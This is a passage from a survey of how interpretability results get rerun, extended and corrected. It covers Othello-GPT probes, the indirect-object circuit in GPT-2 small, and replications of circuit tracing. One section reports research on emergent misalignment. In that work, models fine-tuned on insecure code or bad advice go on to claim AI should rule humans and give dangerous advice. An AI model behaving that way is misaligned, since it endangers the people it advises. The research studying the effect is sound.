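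Growth in the field also makes rising download totals harder to interpret. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched academic databases for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications in Web of Science for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The Web of Science total for "explainable artificial intelligence" roughly doubled over the same period, from 934 to 1,963. If the number of interpretability researchers rises quickly, downloads of the libraries they use will rise too, even if nobody builds on anyone else's results. The libraries may have helped attract those researchers, but download records can't separate that effect from other reasons for joining, such as the success of language models.

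These publication counts are also far too low. As Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out, some relevant papers never use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", and much of the work appeared on blogs and forums that the databases don't cover. They distrusted the results from a third database, PubMed, because in biology and medicine the phrase brings up papers unrelated to neural networks.

The omission of forums matters a great deal. Nobody appears to have published what share of Alignment Forum posts use these libraries, what share reuse another post's code, or whether either share has changed since 2022. Reading the Forum is enough to see its shift towards experiments, but not to establish how many of those experiments build on one another.

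### Teaching

Many people learn these libraries before they have a research question of their own. ARENA, a training programme for alignment research engineers, has interpretability tutorials by Callum McDougall that use TransformerLens and include code to copy, exercises and solutions. The library's documentation recommends them to beginners.

Some of the exercises repeat published research. One tutorial introduces TransformerLens through induction heads. Another replicates *Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 paper on how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Students who finish it have carried out activation patching on a well-known circuit and can start changing the experiment. Such exercises are probably the most common way people repeat interpretability results, but they leave almost no public record. They are also a weak check on those results,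 because students whose numbers differ from the solution will usually assume, correctly in most cases, that they made a mistake.

Teaching can also spread a new artifact quickly. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and promised in a footnote that ARENA's material would switch to it from the 2024 release. The connection was unusually direct because McDougall had a leading part in both the course and the artifact. Students who learn on Gemma Scope 2 may well choose Gemma 3 for their first project because they already have working code for it. Their choice would make the artifact more popular, but it wouldn't show that they had compared it with the alternatives.

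### How far research is concentrated

The best evidence on which models researchers choose is the survey in the NNsight paper. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed works without experiments on models, such as surveys, tutorials and library reports. They also removed papers published before 2019 and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

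Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more, although much better open-weight models had become available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also found that the median open-weight model released in 2019 and 2020 had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model in the surveyed papers. By 2024 the ratio was 10.3.

The method probably understates how much research uses small models, because a paper with ten experiments on GPT-2 and one on a large Llama model counts as a study of Llama. Other limitations make the result less certain. The sample comes from one review's reference list, which is likely to favour well-known papers. Some older models had no MMLU score, so the survey estimated one from models of similar size. Papers from the spring of 2023 may describe experiments that began before the better models came out. The ratio of sizes can also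 rise simply because developers release larger models, even while researchers move to larger ones too.

The difficulty of running large models may explain part of the gap, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected. But a researcher extending a published result about a particular attention head in GPT-2 has to use GPT-2, so some of the small-model papers may be cumulative work in the strictest sense. To find out, someone would have to read them and record which earlier results they started from.

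Model size also doesn't show how concentrated research is on a few models, since 100 papers could study 100 different small models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's table of milestones in mechanistic interpretability gives a rough indication of concentration. Ten of its eleven entries name the model studied. Three used GPT-2, and four used toy models or other small transformers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka chose the milestones themselves, and the latest are from 2023, so the list doesn't show what researchers use now. More recently, at the time of Lindsey and colleagues' post, Circuit Tracer, an open library for making attribution graphs, supported three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. It supported so few partly because each model needs its own trained transcoders.

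SAELens looks like the dominant library for sparse autoencoders, but its lead over dictionary-learning is much larger in downloads than in GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark a project. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 16,800 monthly downloads for SAELens and 194 for dictionary-learning. However, dictionary-learning had been on PyPI for only two months, and PyPI doesn't count code copied straight from GitHub. Dictionary-learning had 253 stars, while SAELens had 484 in December 2024, according to Snyk's *sae-lens* page. Ecosyste.ms listed only 313 stars for SAELens in April 2025, presumably because its figure was out of date.

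Usage is most concentrated in the underlying libraries. SAELens installs TransformerLens, which installs PyTorch and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. *nnterp* calls Transformers the "de facto repository" for implementations of these models. NNsight normally wraps those implementations, and TransformerLens has done the same since version 3.0. If Hugging Face's code for a model contains an error, repeating a TransformerLens experiment in NNsight will reproduce the error. The old `HookedTransformer` class gave researchers a second implementation to compare with Hugging Face's.

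### What better records would contain

Code forks are closer to evidence that people build on earlier work. A fork is a copy of a project's code that another person keeps under their own GitHub account and can change. NNsight had 13 forks in June 2024, and Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* page listed 91 about two years later. SAELens went from 31 in June 2024 to 127 that December. Many people fork a project to propose a small fix or keep a copy, and never return to it. Snyk's count of 50 contributors to SAELens is stronger evidence, because the project had accepted those people's changes. The fork and contributor counts are both for the libraries, though. The forks relevant to cumulative research are copies of the code for a particular experiment, where the second researcher then reports what they changed and found.

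A useful record for a released artifact would list the later papers that loaded it and state whether each one reran, extended or disputed an earlier result. SAELens's release names and IDs and Hugging Face's snapshot hashes already provide the necessary identifiers. The record would include Kane and colleagues' tests on seven of AuditBench's organisms, but not a download of all 56 that nobody opened. For corrections, it would also need to give the original claim, the error, who found it and with which materials, and how much the result changed.

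*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) comes closest to counting independent checks, with a small pilot study of ten alignment papers. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to break the system) of its central claim. The paper does not present the pilot as representative of the field. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two people coding each one, was still in progress.

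The measure is also limited because a paper can cite a replication of its own main claim only if somebody completed one before publication, which is rare in any science. Even the two invited replications in Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads did not test its central claim. A score of zero out of ten could therefore mean that nobody checks alignment results, or that the checks come later. To distinguish between these, a study would have to start from each claim and search the papers and forum posts that followed it.

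## Chains of results that used the same models and code

Checking whether researchers built on a result requires following the papers and posts that came after it. Three results have a long enough record of later work to do this. The first is about a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, the second is about a circuit in GPT-2 small, and the third is about models that become broadly harmful after training on insecure code.

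### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a disc can change colour many times during a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each move was one token naming a square, and the model learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. To check that the model hadn't just memorised games, they trained it again without any game that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of the possible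 games. The error rate rose to 0.02%.

They then asked whether the activations contained the state of the board. Their tool was the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation $x$ by one matrix, and their nonlinear probe used two matrices with a ReLU in between:

$$\text{softmax}(Wx) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2\,x))$$

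Each probe classified a square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was right 79.6% of the time, not far above the 73% that linear probes reached on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe reached 98.3%, but only about 75% on the untrained network, which suggests that it extracted the board from the trained model's activations rather than computing it from the moves. Li and colleagues also edited activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

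Li published the weights, the training games and the code, and Neel Nanda downloaded them. He noticed a neuron that responded to a particular pair of coloured discs on odd-numbered moves, and to the same pair with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. Black and white take turns, so he relabelled every square as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" or "empty". Linear probes then worked almost perfectly. Nanda posted the result on the Alignment Forum after about 20 hours of research, and a fuller version followed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained new probes on the same weights. The table gives the best accuracy in these papers, by year, in per cent.

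| Probe and labels | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3 | 98.7 | 89.2 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 99.6 | 98.6 |

Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues, and regards the 2026 accuracies as lower bounds.

A little algebra shows why the relabelling matters. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $s$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The product $m = sc$ is then 1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose the model stores $m$ along one direction, $u$, and the turn $s$ along another, $t$. The activation is $x = mu + st$, and a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

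$$w \cdot x = m\,(w \cdot u) + s\,(w \cdot t)$$

To recover the colour, the probe needs the product $c = sm$, but no choice of $w$ turns this sum into a product. A black disc pushes the activation towards $u$ on black's turns and away from it on white's, so the effect cancels on average and the linear probe can't detect it. A nonlinear probe can combine the two parts and recover the colour. A linear probe can also recover it if trained only on odd-numbered moves, because $s$ is then constant. This is why Nanda's first linear probes, trained on every other move, worked.

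With a linear representation, researchers can edit the model's representation of the board by adding a vector, whereas Li and colleagues had to run gradient descent through a probe. Nanda and colleagues repeated the editing experiment on 1,000 partial games and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors per game without an edit, 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.10 with vector addition. When the edit erased a disc, it averaged 0.11 errors with gradient descent and 0.02 with vector addition.

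A linear direction can also be split into contributions from each part of the model, because the residual stream is a sum. Nanda and colleagues used this to trace how the model computes which squares are empty. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to the current position, and the accuracy of a probe for empty squares rises from 76.8% before those heads to 98.9% after them. They also found that late in a game, the model often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable, so it probably also uses shortcuts that don't need the whole board.

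Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to the earlier paper and do not contradict it. This is true of its main claim, which they strengthened, but they overturned its statement that the representation has no simple linear form. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear representation, while Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear one. Because everyone was studying the same weights, the result settled their disagreement about this model.

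Other researchers tested the finding on their own models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer Othello model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trains seven kinds of model on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen 2.5. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) keeps the original model design but trains on games with altered rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs, and in another it deletes the trapped discs. When one model learned both ordinary Othello and a variant, a probe direction from one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. Chawla and colleagues also trained a model on a mix of ordinary games and games with scrambled square names. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity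 of about 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 when the same procedure was applied to random directions.

These three studies needed only a good description of how to train a model like Li's, not Li's weights. The weights were essential to more detailed work on individual neurons. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues reported that neuron 421 in layer 1 follows a local rule: if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. They suspected that the model works out the board from many such rules instead of one general procedure.

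Karvonen and Rager then joined a project to find rules automatically. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active its neuron is from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. To test the rules, the researchers ablated the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern, such as a particular diagonal. Across 48 squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where some other line did. The tenfold difference supports the rules, but the probability did not fall that far in most positions, so other parts of the model must contribute.

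*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) returned to the linear probes themselves. A full set has 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, one for each square and label, and nothing relates "A4 is mine" to "A4 is empty". Lee and colleagues gave every square a vector $r_s$ and every label a vector $f_c$, and converted the activation into a matrix $B$ that combines them:

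$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

This probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Its weights also give almost the same directions as the separately trained linear probes. The linear finding was therefore correct but incomplete, like the earlier nonlinear finding.

Garg's paper instead changed how to read the accuracies. Much of the board is predictable without working out which discs have flipped, and Garg measured how much by training classifiers on simple summaries of the moves. The richest summary said who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago. It predicted black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, and mine, yours or empty with 81%. A fairer score is the share of the remaining gap that a probe closes:

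$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}$$

The linear mine-and-yours probe closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The linear black-and-white probe does worse than the baseline, so its accuracy of about 75% is no evidence that it can read the flips. Garg's nonlinear probe closes only 45% of the gap, in large part because of its small training set. If the same baseline applies to the 2023 probe, its 98.7% accuracy closes more than 90% of the gap.

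The most recent study, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), tests whether the model follows the rules as well as representing the board. The model assigns little probability to illegal moves, though this rises to 7.1% near the end of the game. Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into games and measured how much the activation changed from one move to the next. The resulting score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, and about 75% with the best of eight kinds of SAE. The paper also describes Vafa and others' criticism of models trained on human championship games. Such a model may treat the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it, and it mostly produces invalid games after a few of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. Its "world model" is therefore much less reliable than that of the model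 trained on random games.

The Othello work meets all four tests. Researchers reran the original probes, though their linear black-and-white accuracy was about five points lower than Li's. They replicated the main result on new models, extended it to neurons and rules, and corrected the claim about linearity. The claim would probably have been corrected without the release, since training such a small model takes little compute and a new one would have shown the same pattern. But that would have taken longer than a weekend, and Li's group could have replied that the new model was different. The rule for neuron 421, however, applies only to the original weights.

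### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In the sentence "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to", the next word should be "Anna", the indirect object (the person who receives the ball). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the parts of GPT-2 small that produce this answer. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and they sorted those 26 into seven classes.

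They proposed that the model finds both names, identifies which one occurs twice, and predicts the other. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "Paul" to the first. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition in another way. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, Paul) pass the result to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from his name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which studies the same circuit, explains that there are four S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, and that most of their signal is about position, indicating whether to ignore the first or the second name in the opening clause. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and raise its score. The last two classes are negative name movers, which lower that score, and backup name movers, which take over when someone ablates the main ones.

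Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. Let $F$ be the average logit difference between the two names, $M$ the whole model, and $C$ the circuit with everything outside it ablated. A circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$, and theirs retained 87% of $F(M)$. It is complete if removing any set of heads $K$ from the circuit has about the same effect as removing it from the model, so that $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$. It is minimal if every head in it makes a difference in at least one such test. Wang and colleagues reported that the results supported their explanation but showed gaps in it.

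*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gave other researchers a sentence template, a numbered list of heads and a way to score a circuit in GPT-2, whose weights were already public. Arthur Conmy, one of its five authors, soon used all three to test an algorithm called ACDC. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, treats the model as a graph whose edges are connections between components. ACDC works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes an activation from a different prompt and deletes the edge if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

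"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" scored its circuit-finding program by counting how many parts of the hand-found circuits it recovered and how many other parts it included by mistake. On a separate task, which involved comparing two years, the program kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This evaluation was possible only because Wang and colleagues' circuit and a few others like it already existed. But people can miss parts of a circuit, and if the program finds a head that matters and that Wang's group overlooked, the score counts it as an error.

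Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) then questioned the faithfulness score in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They reran tests of published circuits, including this one, and found that the scores depended on details of the ablation as well as on the circuit. A researcher can ablate a head by setting its output to zero, or by replacing it with its average over many prompts or its value on one other prompt. To see how much this choice can matter, suppose the whole model's output favors "Anna" over "Paul" by 3.0, and the circuit supplies 2.0 of this. One head outside the circuit always adds 0.7. Another adds 0.3 when the right answer is "Anna" and subtracts 0.3 when it is "Paul".

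| How the outside heads are ablated | Remaining preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 2.0 | 67% |
| Average over both kinds of prompt | 2.0 + 0.7 = 2.7 | 90% |
| Value from a prompt whose answer is "Paul" | 2.0 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 2.4 | 80% |

The circuit is the same in every row, but each method measures something slightly different, because averaging leaves in place anything that does not depend on the names, while zeroing removes it. Researchers can also ablate a whole head or only its connection to one later component, which changes the score again. A figure such as 87% therefore means little unless the paper gives the exact method used to ablate the rest of the model. Researchers can safely compare two circuits only if they score both with the same code.

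*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* found a different problem, in experiments that patch only one direction of an activation. Suppose the activation has two entries. The first is 1 when the answer is "Anna" and −1 when it is "Paul", but later layers ignore it. Later layers do read the second entry, but it is always 0. Patching only the part of $(1, 0)$ that lies along the diagonal into $(-1, 0)$ gives

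$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second entry is now 1 and the output changes. This makes it look as if the experimenter has found the direction the model uses, but the model never uses the second entry on ordinary prompts. The indirect-object task was a good place to study this illusion because Wang and colleagues had already worked out where the information about the names should be.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the roughly one-fifth of prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. It uses this task because the right answer is a single token, the template makes it easy to vary one thing at a time, and there is earlier work to compare with. The circuit is now so well known that an AI agent that appears to discover it in an experiment may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026)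 prints an answer in which GPT-5, simply asked about the circuit, describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

Judged by the four tests, this work has many reruns, since students repeat the experiment in courses, and many extensions. The corrections concern the methods more than the circuit. Nobody has shown that the name movers do something else, but researchers now have good reason to distrust a single faithfulness percentage. Replication in the strict sense matters less here because the claim is about one model. Since that model was public, most later work needed only a clear paper with a precise list of heads and a template. Shared code mattered mainly for comparing scores.

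### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, sometimes saying that AI should rule over humans or giving dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. When the training requests said that the flawed code was for a security class, the misbehavior outside programming disappeared, so the code alone could not explain it.

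GPT-4o is closed, so outsiders could not study its activations. They could repeat the fine-tuning only through OpenAI's service, for as long as OpenAI offered it. Betley's group published the training data and had also seen a weaker effect in open models, especially the 32-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen 2.5. The effect was hard to study in that model because only about 6% of its answers were misaligned and only 67% were coherent, meaning they made sense as replies. A low coherence rate suggests that fine-tuning has damaged the model in general, so a researcher looking for the mechanism of misalignment may find the mechanism of the damage instead.

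Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) solved much of this problem in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by changing the data. They created three new training sets, one each for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Models trained on these sets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of all answers were coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

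They also made the change to the model as small as possible. A rank-1 LoRA adapter replaces the two thin matrices with two vectors, $a$ and $b$, so a layer's output becomes

$$W_0\,x + \alpha\, b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The adapter measures how far the activation points along a vector $a$ and adds that amount of a second vector $b$. One such adapter could make a model broadly misaligned, so a researcher has only two vectors to explain instead of millions of changed weights. The group then compared separately trained models and found that they had similar directions for misalignment, and that changing activations along these directions changed the models' behaviour.

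Haseeb and Tahir moved from directions to components and found that the same three attention heads were influential after training on each of the three kinds of advice. Their models all came from the same copy of Qwen 2.5 3B, so heads can be compared by number. For the same reason, the shared heads may have more to do with Qwen than with emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that much depends on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues could use the activations that a test question produced before any harmful training to predict how aligned the answer to that question would be afterwards.

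Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training and reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier reports had said that a little corrective training quickly reverses the effect, but most of this apparent recovery vanished once Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. Sudden changes in the adapter's weights, which others had proposed as a sign of misalignment setting in, did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

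*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Model size and the severity of misalignment had a correlation of 0.67. In most cases the models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

This is hard to reconcile with Turner and Soligo's results from half-billion-parameter models. One possible reason is that *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* measures the change from the original model and tests whether the effect is consistent, while Turner and Soligo looked for training sets that produce it strongly. The scoring also adds uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge model or cut-off is used to score the same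 answers. It proposes testing eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and reporting capability, coherence and refusals alongside them. It describes why narrow training generalises so broadly as an open question.

Within two years, researchers have rerun, replicated and extended this work and have begun to correct it, though nobody has yet settled on the right measure. The published code examples helped others confirm the effect on open models. But Turner and Soligo had to replace those examples to produce the effect in smaller and more coherent models, which made work on the mechanism practical. To do this, they needed a clear account of the finding and the questions for testing it. Their own releases have mattered more for later work, since comparing several fine-tuned models is much more informative if everyone trains on the same advice.

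### The limits of selected cases

These three cases are well known because many people built on them. If a hundred groups publish their weights and five attract any follow-up, an account of those five will make releases look far more productive than they are. The cases can show that a shared model or dataset made a particular correction possible, but not how often that happens. To estimate the frequency, someone would have to list every model, dataset and tool released in, say, one month of 2024 and search for later work that used each of them.

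The effect of the files is also hard to separate from that of the people involved. Wattenberg co-wrote the Othello papers of 2022 and 2023 and Lee and colleagues' paper of 2026. Conmy helped to find the indirect-object circuit and then led the project that automated the search for such circuits. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, corrected the Othello result and co-authored work with Turner and Soligo. Someone who can ask the original author questions may be able to use code that a stranger could not. Garg, an independent researcher, tested the Othello weights more than three years after their release, which is better evidence that the files are usable on their own.

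Nobody may have used the Python tool that Singh and colleagues published with their work on Othello neurons. It takes a board pattern and lists the neurons that respond to it, so that other researchers can check whether their own methods find the same neurons. A year later, Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE on the same model, using activations from the layer after which such neurons are common. They describe the tool in their review of earlier work, but ranked the SAEs by how well each separated legal from illegal moves. Garg's probes do not use the tool either. A year is not long, and somebody may have used it without publishing anything. Still, the code was public, its purpose was stated and the model was famous, and Cao's comparison was an obvious opportunity to use it. Li's weights came with a surprising claim that people wanted to check, whereas Singh's tool is useful only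 to researchers who want to validate a new method.

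## Deliberate replications

Most checks on Othello-GPT and emergent misalignment came from people who wanted to build on the earlier result, but researchers sometimes repeat a study mainly to find out whether it holds. The largest organised attempt to do this in interpretability concerns circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs. Anthropic described the method in March 2025 and used it for ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model.

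On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released an open library for making the same graphs on open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as participants in the company's Fellows programme, mentored by two of the method's inventors. EleutherAI published a separate library, and Goodfire wrote its own version for internal use.

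### How to build an attribution graph

In *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a prompt and a set of transcoders, the sparse networks that imitate MLP layers. The program runs the model, records which latents are active, and replaces the MLPs with the transcoders. Error nodes add back whatever the transcoders missed, as the error term does for SAEs, so the substitute model's output matches the original's on that prompt.

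The program then freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt. Every path from one latent to another is now linear, so the input to latent $j$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes $s$, which are the tokens, the active latents and the error nodes:

$$h_j = c_j + \sum_s A_{s \to j}, \qquad A_{i \to j} = f_i\; w_j \cdot (P_{i \to j}\, d_i)$$

Here $c_j$ is a constant, $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ is the direction it writes in, and $w_j$ holds the encoder weights of latent $j$. The matrix $P_{i \to j}$ describes what the frozen model does to a vector on its way from $i$ to $j$. In the earlier example, a latent with value 5 contributed 3 to another latent at the same position. Suppose the second latent is instead at the end of the sentence, and the only path there is a head that copies the vector without changing its direction and scales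 it by an attention weight of 0.4. The contribution is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

Older methods found such influences by ablating one latent at a time, which takes one run per active latent. In a linear system, a single backward pass, the calculation used to compute gradients in training, gives the exact direct influence of every earlier node on one target. The program repeats this with the latents and the most likely next tokens as targets. It includes only enough tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

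The full graph is too dense to read, so the program prunes it. In Hanna and colleagues' sample code, it keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence and the connections that account for 95%. The user then reads the passages that activate each remaining latent, labels the latents, and groups similar ones. The graph is still only a hypothesis about the model, which the user tests by changing some latents and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

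### What the open versions reproduced

One of Anthropic's examples was the two-step task of naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Hanna and colleagues traced Gemma 2 2B on "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" and found latents for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, as Anthropic had in its own model. A similar prompt about Oakland activated latents for California.

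They then intervened on the Dallas prompt in layers 16 to 21, multiplying the Texas latents by −4 and raising the California latents to ten times their original value. This lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.441 to 0.087 and made "Sacramento" the top answer, at 0.303. These interventions are very strong. A latent is never negative in an ordinary run, so multiplying it by −4 does more than switch it off. The test shows that these directions can control which state's capital the model names, but it is weaker evidence about how much the model relies on them at their normal strength.

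Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports testing the two steps separately. Suppressing the "capital" latents made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" latents made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls this strong evidence for the proposed steps, but not proof.

Hanna and colleagues also reproduced a second example. Gemma normally continues the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays" with "baloncesto" and then keeps writing in Spanish. When they multiplied its Spanish latents by −2, it continued in English, still about basketball.

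Lindsey and colleagues say in the five organisations' joint review of this work, published on 6 August 2025, that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings, but that the mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. In the Dallas example, Gemma also had shortcuts that led straight from Dallas to Austin. Graphs for rhymes were harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appeared to combine latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with latents for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the models really combine such rough rules or whether the transcoders split one rule into pieces.

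The work relied heavily on shared tools and artifacts. Hanna and Piotrowski built their library on TransformerLens, used Gemma Scope's transcoders for some of the graphs, and put the tool on Neuronpedia. But the groups were not independent of the method's inventors. Lin writes that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method properly, and Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen co-wrote the original papers, the library paper and the review. The results therefore show that other groups can use the method with the inventors' help, but are less informative about how well an outside group would do with only the published description.

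### Two accounts of "greater than" in GPT-2

Goodfire chose a task that already had a published explanation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this ability to MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

For Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with 589,824 latents on 100 million tokens. They made one graph, for the 1711 prompt, and selected the 16 most influential latents for each of the ten likeliest answers. To see what each latent did, they applied the 2023 paper's measure. For a latent $i$ and a possible answer $t$, it is

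$$\text{effect}(i, t) = f_i \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_i^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot u_t$$

where $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is what the latent writes to layer $\ell$ and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for $t$. They calculated this for about 100 starting years.

Some latents looked familiar, but many did not behave like a general rule for "greater than". The most influential latent for the answer 18 favoured numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One fairly influential latent favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones. The passages that activated it most included "pros and cons" and "right or wrong", so it may respond to opposites in general.

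Both groups studied the same weights, so the difference must come from their methods. Goodfire selected latents using one prompt, whereas the 2023 paper combined many. Goodfire's researchers suggest that combining prompts might remove some of the odd latents. They also warn that the measure was designed for ordinary transformer components and may not suit latents that write to several layers. For some latents, its results did not match the passages that activated them most.

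Hanna, the first author of the 2023 paper, co-wrote the part of the joint review that discusses this reanalysis. That part attributes the narrow latents to the way training rewards sparse transcoders and suggests comparing graphs for many inputs. Nobody has shown that either account is wrong, and this comparison would be a good way to test them.

### Limits of the graphs

The sparsity penalty causes the preference for narrow latents. Suppose a model stores the digits 0 to 9 as ten points on a circle. Describing a point usually takes two latents from a dictionary with latents for up, down, left and right, but only one from a dictionary with a separate latent for each digit. The penalty counts active latents, so it favours the second dictionary even though it is larger. But a list of that dictionary's active latents doesn't show that the digits form a circle.

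Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have presented evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but in attribution graphs for addition, the same ability looks like a lookup table, with latents for particular combinations of inputs.

Each graph also describes only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. The error nodes can be so large that most of the influence comes from parts nobody can interpret, and Lindsey and colleagues report that this often stopped them from tracing the circuits they wanted. The program also freezes attention, so the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. By April 2026, the research group OpenMOSS had extended the method to attention, and Neuronpedia offered its graphs for Qwen 3 1.7B.

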